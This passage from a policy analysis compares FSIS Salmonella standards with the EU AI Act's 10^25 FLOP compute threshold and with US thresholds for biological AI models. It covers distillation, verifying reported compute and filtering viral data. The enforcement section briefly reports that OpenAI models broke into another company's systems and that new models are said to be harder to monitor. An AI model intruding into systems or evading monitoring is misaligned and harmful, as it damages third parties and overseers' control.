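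An industry association replied, in a statement carried by Just Food, that the FDA had set a very high bar and that the safety of seafood was not in doubt. A firm with an incomplete plan may sell safe fish, but the FDA could not test the association's claim about safety because it lacked before-and-after data like USDA's for meat. News On 6, a Tulsa television station, reported that the seafood programme was supposed to prevent 60,000 of an estimated 114,000 food poisonings a year. Three years later, the FDA did not know how many poisonings the plans had prevented, although it knew how many plans were complete.

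### Supreme Beef

Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas company, bought beef and ground it. In the first set of tests, which began in November 1998, 47 percent of its samples contained Salmonella. In the second set, 20.8 percent (11 of 53) did. A plant exactly at the 7.5 percent limit would get 11 or more positives only about once in 600 sets, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The company said its own tests of matching samples found a rate of 7.5 percent.

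In October 1999, with the third set of Salmonella tests also going badly, FSIS prepared to withdraw its inspectors. The company sued on the day they were due to leave, arguing that the Salmonella had arrived with the meat. The Dallas Observer's *Sour Victory* reported that even USDA agreed that the plant was clean. The beef had already passed USDA inspection at the slaughterhouse, and the owner could not see why the department was blaming him for the bacteria in it.

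A lower court ruled for Supreme Beef Processors in 2000, and a federal appeals court agreed in December 2001. The appeals court's opinion, *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (Higginbotham, 2001), focused on one word in the meat inspection law, which lets the department act when insanitary conditions may have "rendered" meat harmful to health. The court read this to mean that something must have happened to the meat inside the plant, so the law did not allow the department to regulate the condition of meat before it arrived. The court also held that Salmonella does not make raw beef harmful in the legal sense, because ordinary cooking kills it.

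The department had argued that Salmonella was a proxy, because a high level suggested that a plant lacked the controls it needed against other, more dangerous bacteria. Higginbotham was sceptical, and pointed to a passage in the 1996 rule where FSIS described reducing Salmonella itself as the goal. Whether or not Salmonella was a good proxy for a plant's controls, the test also counted bacteria that came from outside the plant.

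CIDRAP News' *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001) reported that the ruling took away USDA's power to close plants for exceeding the standard. Senator Tom Harkin introduced a bill to restore that power. The American Meat Institute opposed the bill, observers quoted by Frontline thought it was unlikely to pass, and it never became law. The Consumer Federation of America (2015) counts the case among the main reasons for FSIS's weak enforcement.

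### Who controls the measured outcome?

The court was interpreting the wording of a law and did not decide whether holding a grinder responsible for the meat it buys would be good policy. FSIS had expected the problem in 1996, when it advised grinders that they might need to write Salmonella requirements into their contracts with suppliers. A grinder can choose its suppliers, test deliveries and send bad ones back. If enough grinders did this, slaughterhouses would have a reason to produce cleaner meat, which they can do with hot water, steam and acid washes that a grinder cannot use. But a small grinder may have little bargaining power, and testing deliveries has the same drawbacks as testing finished meat.

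Mixing makes it difficult to test meat before and after grinding and hold the grinder responsible only for the difference, though that might seem fairer. Suppose 5 percent of the pieces of beef that arrive carry Salmonella, and each batch combines ten pieces at random. The chance that a batch contains at least one contaminated piece is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. The share of contaminated samples could rise from 5 percent to as much as 40 percent even if nobody in the plant added any bacteria.

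A management duty works better when control is divided, because it can require a company to check things it cannot directly change. For example, tuna can become toxic if it gets too warm, so a processor's first step is to make sure the crew chilled the fish properly on the boat. The processor doesn't control the crew, but it can ask for temperature records and refuse the catch. A limit on harm from AI would have the same problem of divided control, since the outcome also depends on users and on companies that build products with the model.

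### The limits after Supreme Beef

FSIS kept testing for Salmonella, but exceeding the limit became a trigger for closer scrutiny instead of a violation that could close a plant by itself. GAO describes guidance from July 2002 under which FSIS would assess a plant's procedures after one failed set of tests. After a second, the plant would have to reassess its hazard plan, and FSIS would then review the plan in depth.

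FSIS later began publishing how individual plants perform against its Salmonella limits for chicken and turkey, such as the limit of 15.4 percent for chicken parts, in place since 2016. In 2019 it proposed a similar system for plants that produce more than 50,000 pounds of raw ground beef and beef trimmings a day. FSIS would take a sample every week and use the latest 48 results to list each plant on its website as "meeting" or "not meeting" the standard. The National Provisioner, a trade magazine, noted that smaller plants would be exempt from the standard, although FSIS would still test some of their meat for Salmonella. Production volume would therefore determine which plants had to meet an outcome standard. This is partly a matter of measurement, since a plant that FSIS samples only a few times a year would take many years to accumulate 48 results.

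In 2024 FSIS proposed a much stricter rule for raw chicken and turkey. According to the Meat Institute's *Economic Analysis of FSIS Salmonella Controls* (2025), it would have set zero tolerance for certain types of Salmonella at or above 10 colony-forming units (a measure of live bacteria) per gram. Poultry at or above that level would have been legally adulterated, so companies could not have sold it, regardless of where the bacteria came from. USDA has treated one dangerous strain of E. coli in ground beef this way since 1994, after an outbreak linked to fast-food burgers killed four children.

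FSIS withdrew the poultry proposal in April 2025. It had already decided to apply a similar rule to breaded, stuffed raw chicken, which shoppers can mistake for a cooked product, but it postponed enforcement in 2025. At the start of 2026, companies could still legally sell most raw chicken containing Salmonella. A plant that exceeded its limit faced bad publicity and closer inspection rather than automatic closure.

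## The European Union's 10^25 line and how well training compute tracks risk

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, starts from the amount of computation used to train an AI model, because nobody can test a model for catastrophic risk the way FSIS tests beef for Salmonella.

The Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or turn a written description into images or video. Training a billion-parameter model on a large body of text typically takes about 10^23 FLOP. The figure is only indicative, and a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is outside the Act's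 definition. Developers in the lower tier must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that can spread through the many products built on one model. A model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The legal trigger is therefore a capability threshold, which rises as the best models improve. Training compute serves as evidence of these capabilities, and Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, describes compute as one of several possible approximations and says the Commission should adjust the figure and supplement it with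 benchmarks.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will. Since developers reserve chips long before a large training run, the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before they start. They report it to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how they calculated it.

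A developer whose estimate is below the 10^25 line has to keep counting the compute it uses on the model. The Commission treats everything a company builds on one large pre-training run as the same model, before and after release. If a company used 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and another 2.5 × 10^24 a year later to teach the model to write software, the total would be 1.05 × 10^25 and the company would have two weeks to notify the Commission.

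The developer can contest the presumption but has to supply the evidence. It would normally use benchmark scores, or forecasts of them, to try to show that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission also considers how far the model's training compute exceeds the line. It does not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption, just as a good valve does not exempt a tank of chlorine from OSHA's rule. The duties continue while the Commission decides and end if it agrees with the developer, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

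The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line, and an alert from a panel of independent scientists can prompt it to do so. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's number of parameters, training data, training compute, benchmark results and autonomy, as well as the kinds of input and output it handles, the tools it can use and how many people use it. The annex presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. This presumption could cover a small but very popular model. It is less useful for a model that people download and run themselves, because such a model may have no registered users.

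According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Its documentation then has to cover only the changes. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a third of that is about 1.3 × 10^25. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without becoming responsible for the result, though a new model trained with that much compute would be above the 10^25 line. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP instead.

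### Duties and enforcement

Developers in the upper tier must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout each model's life. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Open-source models are not exempt from any of these duties. The duties are mostly management-based, because the Act does not set a maximum level of risk.

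Most of the companies concerned have signed a code of practice that spells out how to comply. A company that prefers another method must persuade the Commission that the method is adequate. Formal technical standards would give companies more legal certainty, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked the European standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updates.

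The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them followed a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand information, test a model, require safeguards, order a model off the market and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a company just for refusing to answer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission said in a statement on its enforcement powers that it would still begin with technical discussions and use the formal powers if the discussions were not enough.

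The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). It relies heavily on what companies disclose. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a corporate blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems in July, Gao (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents and how they had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

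In May 2026 the EU amended the Act, mainly to postpone its rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as those in regulated products. The amendment left the 10^25 line unchanged.

### The case for starting with compute

Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests or risk estimates would be better proxies for risk than compute, but these are hard to produce and mostly unavailable before training. Compute is easy to calculate in advance, and outsiders such as the cloud company that rents out the chips can check it. A developer that uses less compute to stay under the threshold will generally get a weaker model, unless it also has better methods. And because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small firms, which some American states also do with a revenue test.

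The technical basis for the proxy is a set of regularities known as scaling laws. In a 2022 study, a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula to their errors:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For the team's Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Ten times as much compute, divided evenly between a larger model and more text, gives 1.86. Under the formula, no amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.69, so the tenfold increase removes about 29 percent of the loss above that minimum.

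A lower loss usually means a more capable model, but the formula does not give the loss at which a model becomes able to help with a particular task, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software. Its constants also hold only for one training method and one kind of data, and developers keep changing both.

### The case against

Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to regulate by. Better data, further training and the use of tools can make a model more capable with little extra compute. She pointed out that newer small models often outperform older large ones, as Meta's Llama 3 8B did with Falcon 180B, an Abu Dhabi model released the year before. If a government uses a threshold, she would prefer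 one that adjusts automatically to the distribution of models and is used with other measures of risk.

The policy analyst Dean Ball was more concerned with incentives. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he compared compute with the amount of capital that American law uses to decide how strictly to regulate a bank. Banks generally want to grow, so they have a reason to cross the threshold. But compute is an expense that every developer already wants to cut, and a threshold gives developers another reason to cut it.

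Ball also expected problems whether regulators raised the line or left it unchanged. If they raised it as frontier models used more compute, it would cover only the largest companies, which he believed already tested their models seriously, while smaller companies would soon reach the same ability with less compute. If they left it unchanged, it would eventually cover much of the industry. The incidents the Commission is now asking about weaken his objection to raising the line, since they happened at two of the largest companies.

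Both critics illustrate their case partly with parameter counts, which exaggerate the difference in compute. Falcon 180B has more than 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but its developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion. The usual formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama, so Falcon used about five times as much compute.

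Ball's example was a Cohere model that he said had outperformed the original GPT-4 with about an eighteenth of the parameters. OpenAI has never confirmed GPT-4's size, but according to widely reported figures, it used only about 280 billion of its 1.8 trillion parameters for each token, while Cohere's model used all 104 billion. By those figures, training GPT-4 on the same amount of text would have taken less than three times as much compute as training Cohere's model.

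### Where compute and capability came apart

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, provides stronger evidence for the critics. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion work on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the European line. The table compares it with Meta's models from five months earlier and with two that DeepSeek released in January 2025. The last column gives the scores that Meta and DeepSeek reported on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

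| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^25 | GPQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 0.07 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 0.63 | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.33 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 3.5 × 10^24 | 0.35 | 72% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | About 9 × 10^23 | 0.09 | 49% |

Among Meta's Llama models, which share a method and a release date, those trained with more compute consistently scored higher on GPQA. But V3, from another company, outscored the largest Llama with less than a tenth of the compute, and only the Llama was above the 10^25 line. GPQA does not measure danger, but if the line tracks general ability this poorly, it is unlikely to track the ability to cause harm any better.

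DeepSeek made R1 from V3 by reinforcement learning. The model attempted many problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming, and training strengthened the reasoning that led to correct answers. DeepSeek reported that this stage took about 147,000 chip-hours, about 5 percent of the 2.8 million used for V3. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 39 to 80 percent.

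The last model in the table was made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. DeepSeek took a model with about 7 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen family and trained it on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1. The resulting model scored 56 percent in the same competition, ahead of V3, which has nearly a hundred times as many parameters. If each example was 10,000 tokens long and the small model went through them all twice, this training took about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute Alibaba had used. Another company doing the same thing would be far below the one-third threshold for modified models. The recital on counting compute mentions the generation of synthetic data but not the compute used to train the model that generates it. Distillation does not copy everything, however, and the small model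 was still far behind R1 on the science questions.

A model trained with less compute can also outperform one from the same company trained with more. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than its GPT-4.5, released that February. OpenAI published neither figure. Epoch AI attributed the drop to OpenAI finding it more worthwhile to spend on reinforcement learning with a smaller model than on another very large pre-training run. On a test of fixing real software bugs, GPT-4.5 scored 38 percent and GPT-5 scored 75 percent. Both models were probably above the European line, but a line set between them would have covered GPT-4.5 and not the stronger GPT-5.

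### Better methods and reinforcement learning

Such reversals are more likely between models of different ages, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT, led by Anson Ho, estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Performance that took 10^25 FLOP at the start of a three-year period would take the following amount at the end:

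10^25 × 2^(−36/8) ≈ 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP

At the ends of the range, the result is 7 × 10^22 or 1.7 × 10^24 floating-point operations. A developer could therefore stay well below the line and still match a model that was just above it three years earlier.

Small developers, who have less compute, may benefit less than that average suggests. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested individual improvements in 2025 and found that much of the historical gain came from changes that help large models most, especially the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

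Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to decide which compute to count. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, because later stages usually added about 1 percent. In July 2025, xAI reported that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, so counting only pre-training would have left out about half the total. The EU's decision to count later stages now looks better, although it would not have put R1 over the line, because R1's reinforcement learning used little compute.

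Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. By those estimates, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^25 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Computation at use

A developer or user can also make a finished model more capable by giving it more computation for each task. R1 writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Another method is to have the model try many times and keep an answer that works. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is:

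1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that can exploit a software flaw in 2 percent of attempts has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Repeated attempts work best where success is easy to recognise, as it often is when breaking into a computer, and work poorly where checking an answer takes weeks in a laboratory.

The extra computation is tiny compared with training. A model with 50 billion active parameters needs about 100 billion operations for each token it writes. If each of the 100 attempts is 20,000 tokens long, together they take 2 × 10^17 operations, one fifty-millionth of the European line. A company serving millions of users can easily perform 10^25 operations answering harmless requests, so a simple threshold on computation during use would mostly measure how popular a model is.

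In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that the European, American and British approaches ignore the computation a model uses when it runs. He describes four ways other researchers had identified to get around a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computation when the model runs. As an illustration, he suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that can think for longer or try repeatedly. He does not measure this hundredfold reduction, which would vary by task.

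Ansari then rates 20 ways of governing models in use, such as monitoring their reasoning or limiting what an agent can do. Major companies already sell or operate the technology behind 15 of them. But he judges none adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and people who fine-tune a model can remove its built-in safeguards. Checking individual requests also intrudes much more on users' privacy than checking a training run. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, though a second person rated seven of the 20 and agreed on five.

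### Checking the reported number

The Commission receives an estimate of training compute from the company, whereas a sulphur dioxide monitor measures the gas in the stack directly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to confirm that a developer's figure was right or that the developer had disclosed every relevant training run. In November, three policy organisations asked the EU, in an open letter described by Uuk, to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute and test results.

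Developers close to the line are more likely to choose a favourable estimate of their training compute than to lie about it, especially where the rules leave room to argue about which experiments count. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in the newsletter Transformer in 2024, argued that a company spending hundreds of millions on a model was unlikely to lie to the government about it when it would probably get caught. Volkswagen lied with far more at stake, but the comparison has limits, since a developer needs many employees and usually a cloud company to train a large model, and any of them might report a lie.

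Cloud companies' billing records are the most practical check available now. They show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. In one set of tests, software correctly distinguished AI training from other work 95 percent of the time, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their work. Billing records do not cover developers that own their chips, and each company's records show only what a customer rented from that company.

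Electricity use provides another check on reported compute. At 40 percent of its peak speed, an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the run uses about 10 gigawatt-hours. But chips may run at anywhere from 20 to 60 percent of peak, so the same electricity could produce anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 operations. An inspector could use the electricity bill to expose a company that had used 4 × 10^25 operations and reported 9 × 10^24, but could not settle a dispute near the 10^25 line. The bill also does not show what the chips were computing.

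A tamper-resistant meter inside each chip would be more precise. H100 chips already have counters that track operations, but these are meant for finding faults, and a determined owner could interfere with them. One proposed alternative would take up less than 1 percent of the chip. Ansari cites estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the meters. The history of compute thresholds so far suggests that the EU will have to change its line well before then.

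### How many models are above the line

Outsiders have to estimate the compute used in most training runs, so counts of models above 10^25 vary. The compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions reported 12 notable models above the line in April 2026, crediting Epoch AI. A month later, its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* gave a figure of more than 30, also from Epoch AI. Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 by June 2025, so the lower figure probably comes from a narrower selection. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to cross the line in the following months. The legal count could be lower than these databases suggest, because the Commission treats successive versions from one pre-training run as a single model.

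*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts how many models different training-compute thresholds will cover. It compares fixed thresholds with a frontier-relative one, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far.

| Line | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^25 | 103 to 306 models in total by the end of 2028 |
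| Fixed at 10^26 | 45 to 148 models in total by the end of 2028 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 to 16 new models a year, 2025 to 2028 |

The ranges for the fixed lines are 90 percent intervals, while those for the relative line are median forecasts. Under the fixed lines, the number of new models grows each year. With the evaluation unit's present staff, the 10^25 forecast works out to three to nine models per person. Many of these models would come from the same few companies and could share much of their paperwork, but each would still need its own tests.

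The line is also becoming less effective at sparing small firms. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting enough chips to reach it cost about $7 million in 2024. If the price of computation fell by 30 percent a year, that cost would drop to about $3.4 million after two years and $1.7 million after four. The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, so a line set at the frontier would equal only one-sixteenth of the largest run's compute two years later.

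### Can a cheap second step or a moving line fix the filter?

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that an inaccurate filter is acceptable if the next step imposes little burden. Transformer describes a system where regulators test every model above the line and restrict only those that prove dangerous. Without a filter, developers or officials would have to run expensive tests on thousands of models, most of them obviously harmless, and small companies would suffer most.

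This answers the complaint that the line catches low-risk models, but not the complaint that it misses risky ones, because models below the line never reach the second step. Lawmakers could lower the line, but covering V3 and R1 would require a line of about 3 × 10^24, which would also bring in Llama 3.1 70B and many other models. Covering the small distilled model would require a line below 10^24.

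The European second step is also fairly demanding. All the upper-tier duties apply as soon as a model crosses the line, and a developer can avoid them mainly by proving that its model lags behind the best. Heim and Koessler consider the European system broadly consistent with their advice, since most of the duties involve identifying risks. A less demanding version would add a stage in between. Developers of models above a lower line, perhaps 10^24, would run a standard set of automated tests, and only models with high scores would face the full duties.

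The other reply is that lawmakers can update the line. The EU made this easier than Congress made it for OSHA, because the Commission can change the figure without a new law. Yet the Commission has been slow to act. France and Germany were already pressing for a higher line in July 2025, to reduce the burden on their own companies. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to brief governments on an update that September. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the line to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, and at the end of July 2026 Article 51 still gave 10^25.

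A single threshold cannot correct both kinds of error. The growing number of unremarkable models crossing 10^25 is a reason to raise the line, but better methods and distillation are making smaller models more capable, which is a reason to lower it. The Act lets the Commission raise the line and designate exceptional models below it. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note in February listed a review of the compute line among the year's priorities but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. If the Commission raises the line before it can reliably identify capable models below it, it will capture fewer unremarkable models but miss more of the capable ones.

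A threshold that rose automatically with the largest training run would not depend on the Commission acting in time. But it would release providers of older models from their duties whenever someone trained a much larger one, even though a model that can help someone make a weapon is no less dangerous after a better model comes out. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities has the same weakness, because it compares each model with the most advanced ones.

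## Biological models: a lower compute line and thresholds on training data

The European compute threshold applies to general-purpose models regardless of their training data. The first compute threshold that any government put into force did depend on the data. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, set it at 10^26 operations for models in general and 10^23 for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". Biological sequences are the strings of letters that describe DNA, RNA and proteins. A model can learn patterns in them much as a language model learns patterns in text, and can then predict a protein's shape or propose a new protein. Scientists use such models to develop drugs and vaccines, but somebody might also use one to make a virus more dangerous.

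The order (Federal Register, 2023) does not explain why the second line was a thousand times lower. The likely reason is that biological models are much smaller. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools generally take about a hundredth as much compute to train as general-purpose models. The largest biological model known in 2023 had taken about 6 × 10^23 operations to train, so a single line at 10^26 would have missed every known biological model.

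### What developers had to report

Crossing either line triggered only a duty to report. A developer had to tell the Department of Commerce what it was training or planning to train, who held the model's parameters and how it protected them from theft. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm, including any results on whether the model made it easier for non-state groups to obtain biological weapons. The order did not require developers to meet a safety standard or get permission to train or release a model.

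Both lines were provisional, and the department was supposed to write technical conditions to replace them. In January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. It treated the answers as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone ever reported a biological model. That September it proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would require developers to report every quarter on their recent activities and their plans for the next six months. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a law firm's summary of the proposal, gives only the 10^26 line for models, which suggests the department meant to drop the biological one. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final.

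The EU has no equivalent line, and a model that produces only DNA sequences would probably fall outside its definition of a general-purpose model, however much compute its training used.

### Which models are above 10^23

Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found one biological model above the compute line in early 2024, xTrimoPGLM-100B, and more than a dozen within a factor of ten of the line. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap had trained xTrimoPGLM-100B, so the American order probably did not apply to it. Later models have exceeded the line by more. Biohub's *ESM3* reports more than 10^24 operations for the largest version of ESM3, a protein model. Evo 2, a DNA model released a month after the order's repeal, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.2 × 10^24 operations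 by the usual formula.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Mainly biological data? | Over the line that applied to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 (40 billion parameters) | About 2.2 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
| ESM3 (98 billion) | Over 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | About 6 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| Galactica (120 billion) | Over 10^23 | No, mostly text | No |
| ESM-2 (15 billion) | At least 10^22 | Yes | No |

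Nobody has a complete count of the biological models that cross the compute line. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024, found compute estimates for only a small subset, ranging from 10^17 to 10^24 operations. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, crossing the line at 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000, which other groups, including well-funded university laboratories, could afford.

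The line is poorly matched to the models that worry biosecurity specialists. In comments to the government on the order, the nonprofit SecureBio named ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion, two specialised tools for designing proteins. Such tools usually need less compute than large protein language models. When Epoch AI compared the most compute-intensive model of each kind, the specialised tool used about a tenth as much. The line also missed ESM-2, the model that other developers of biological models most often build on. Because the line covered only sequence data, it would not have covered MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that designs small molecules, at any level of compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, describes how MegaSyn proposed tens of thousands of toxic molecules in under six hours when researchers repurposed it.

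Epoch AI's survey concludes that compute is probably not the main bottleneck for biological models, and may matter even less for misuse. Progress seems to depend more on having enough good data. If that is right, lowering the compute threshold again would cover many harmless academic models without reliably covering the dangerous ones.

### The word "primarily"

The order used the kind of data to decide which compute line applied, but it did not define "primarily". Epoch AI pointed out that a developer could include every known protein sequence in a large general model without reaching the 10^26 line or making biology the majority of the data. Public databases held about 7 billion protein sequences. If the average sequence is 250 letters long and each letter counts as a token, these sequences contain 1.75 trillion tokens. A model trained with 10^25 operations typically sees about 10 trillion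 tokens, so the proteins would make up less than a fifth of its training data.

Developers could also dilute the data deliberately. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk (2024)* warns that a definition based on the share of biological data is easy to manipulate. A developer with a trillion tokens of protein data could add slightly more than a trillion tokens of English and fall outside the definition without removing anything dangerous. A limit on the absolute amount of biological data would prevent this, but it would still count a wheat gene and a virus gene equally.

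About 2 percent of the entries in UniProtKB, a major protein database, come from viruses. A developer that removed them all would reduce its training compute by roughly 2 percent, and its data would still be "primarily biological". The order's trigger therefore could not be used to tell which models had been trained on viral proteins.

### Leaving viruses out

Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released for anyone to download, was trained on DNA from across the tree of life. Its developers voluntarily left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi), including those that infect people. ESM3's developers similarly excluded many viral proteins from the version they released openly.

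Few others have done the same. In Epoch AI's survey, 1.4 percent of biological models other than frontier language models had any documented safeguard, and about a third of those had filtered their training data. That works out to about six models.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evo 2, whose training data left out human viruses, did poorly on tasks involving them. Nobody has trained an otherwise identical model with the viruses included, so it is hard to say how much of the poor performance the exclusion caused. The UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford made this kind of comparison with a family of smaller protein models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models trained without viral proteins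 were worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins and almost as good on everything else. The gap on viral proteins was wider for larger models, although it varied between virus families.

Maiwald and colleagues call excluding data from training "moderately effective" but not durable, because someone who has both the model and the missing data can reverse the effect. This matters most for models that anyone can download, such as Evo 2, because a company that keeps its model on its own servers can control what people do to it.

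Exclusion may also remove less ability than it appears to. *ViroBench (2026)* tested DNA models on classifying viruses and found that the range of viruses in a model's training data generally mattered more than the model's size. Yet the largest Evo 2 rivalled or beat some models built for viral data, so a large model can evidently learn some things about viruses from the DNA of other organisms. Classifying viruses is very different from designing one, and neither study tested whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

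A law could exempt developers that leave hazardous data out of training. This would give them a better incentive than a pure compute line, since they would avoid the duty by making a less dangerous model. For a downloadable model, though, the exemption would depend on a safeguard that the developer cannot maintain after release.

### Controlling the data at its source

Excluding data from training may fail if people can get that data themselves, so one answer is to make the most hazardous data harder to get. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five biosecurity data levels, named in imitation of laboratory biosafety levels, though the two scales are unrelated.

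| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs of who takes what |
| 2 | How potentially pandemic animal viruses spread between species and survive | Also proof of the researcher's identity |
| 3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use, in a secure computing environment |
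| 4 | Variants of potentially pandemic human viruses that are more dangerous than natural strains | Advance screening, also in a secure environment |

Researchers would run their programs inside the secure environment instead of downloading the data, and staff would check anything they took out. They could not take out the parameters of a model trained on the most hazardous data. England's OpenSAFELY already gives researchers access to health records in a similar way, though such systems have not had to handle large AI training runs.

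The sensitivity of the data triggers the duty, which falls first on the laboratory that creates the data. A scientist would classify a dataset before collecting it, a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline, and the scientist could appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an expert board to write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as recipients of government grants. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls of this kind, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

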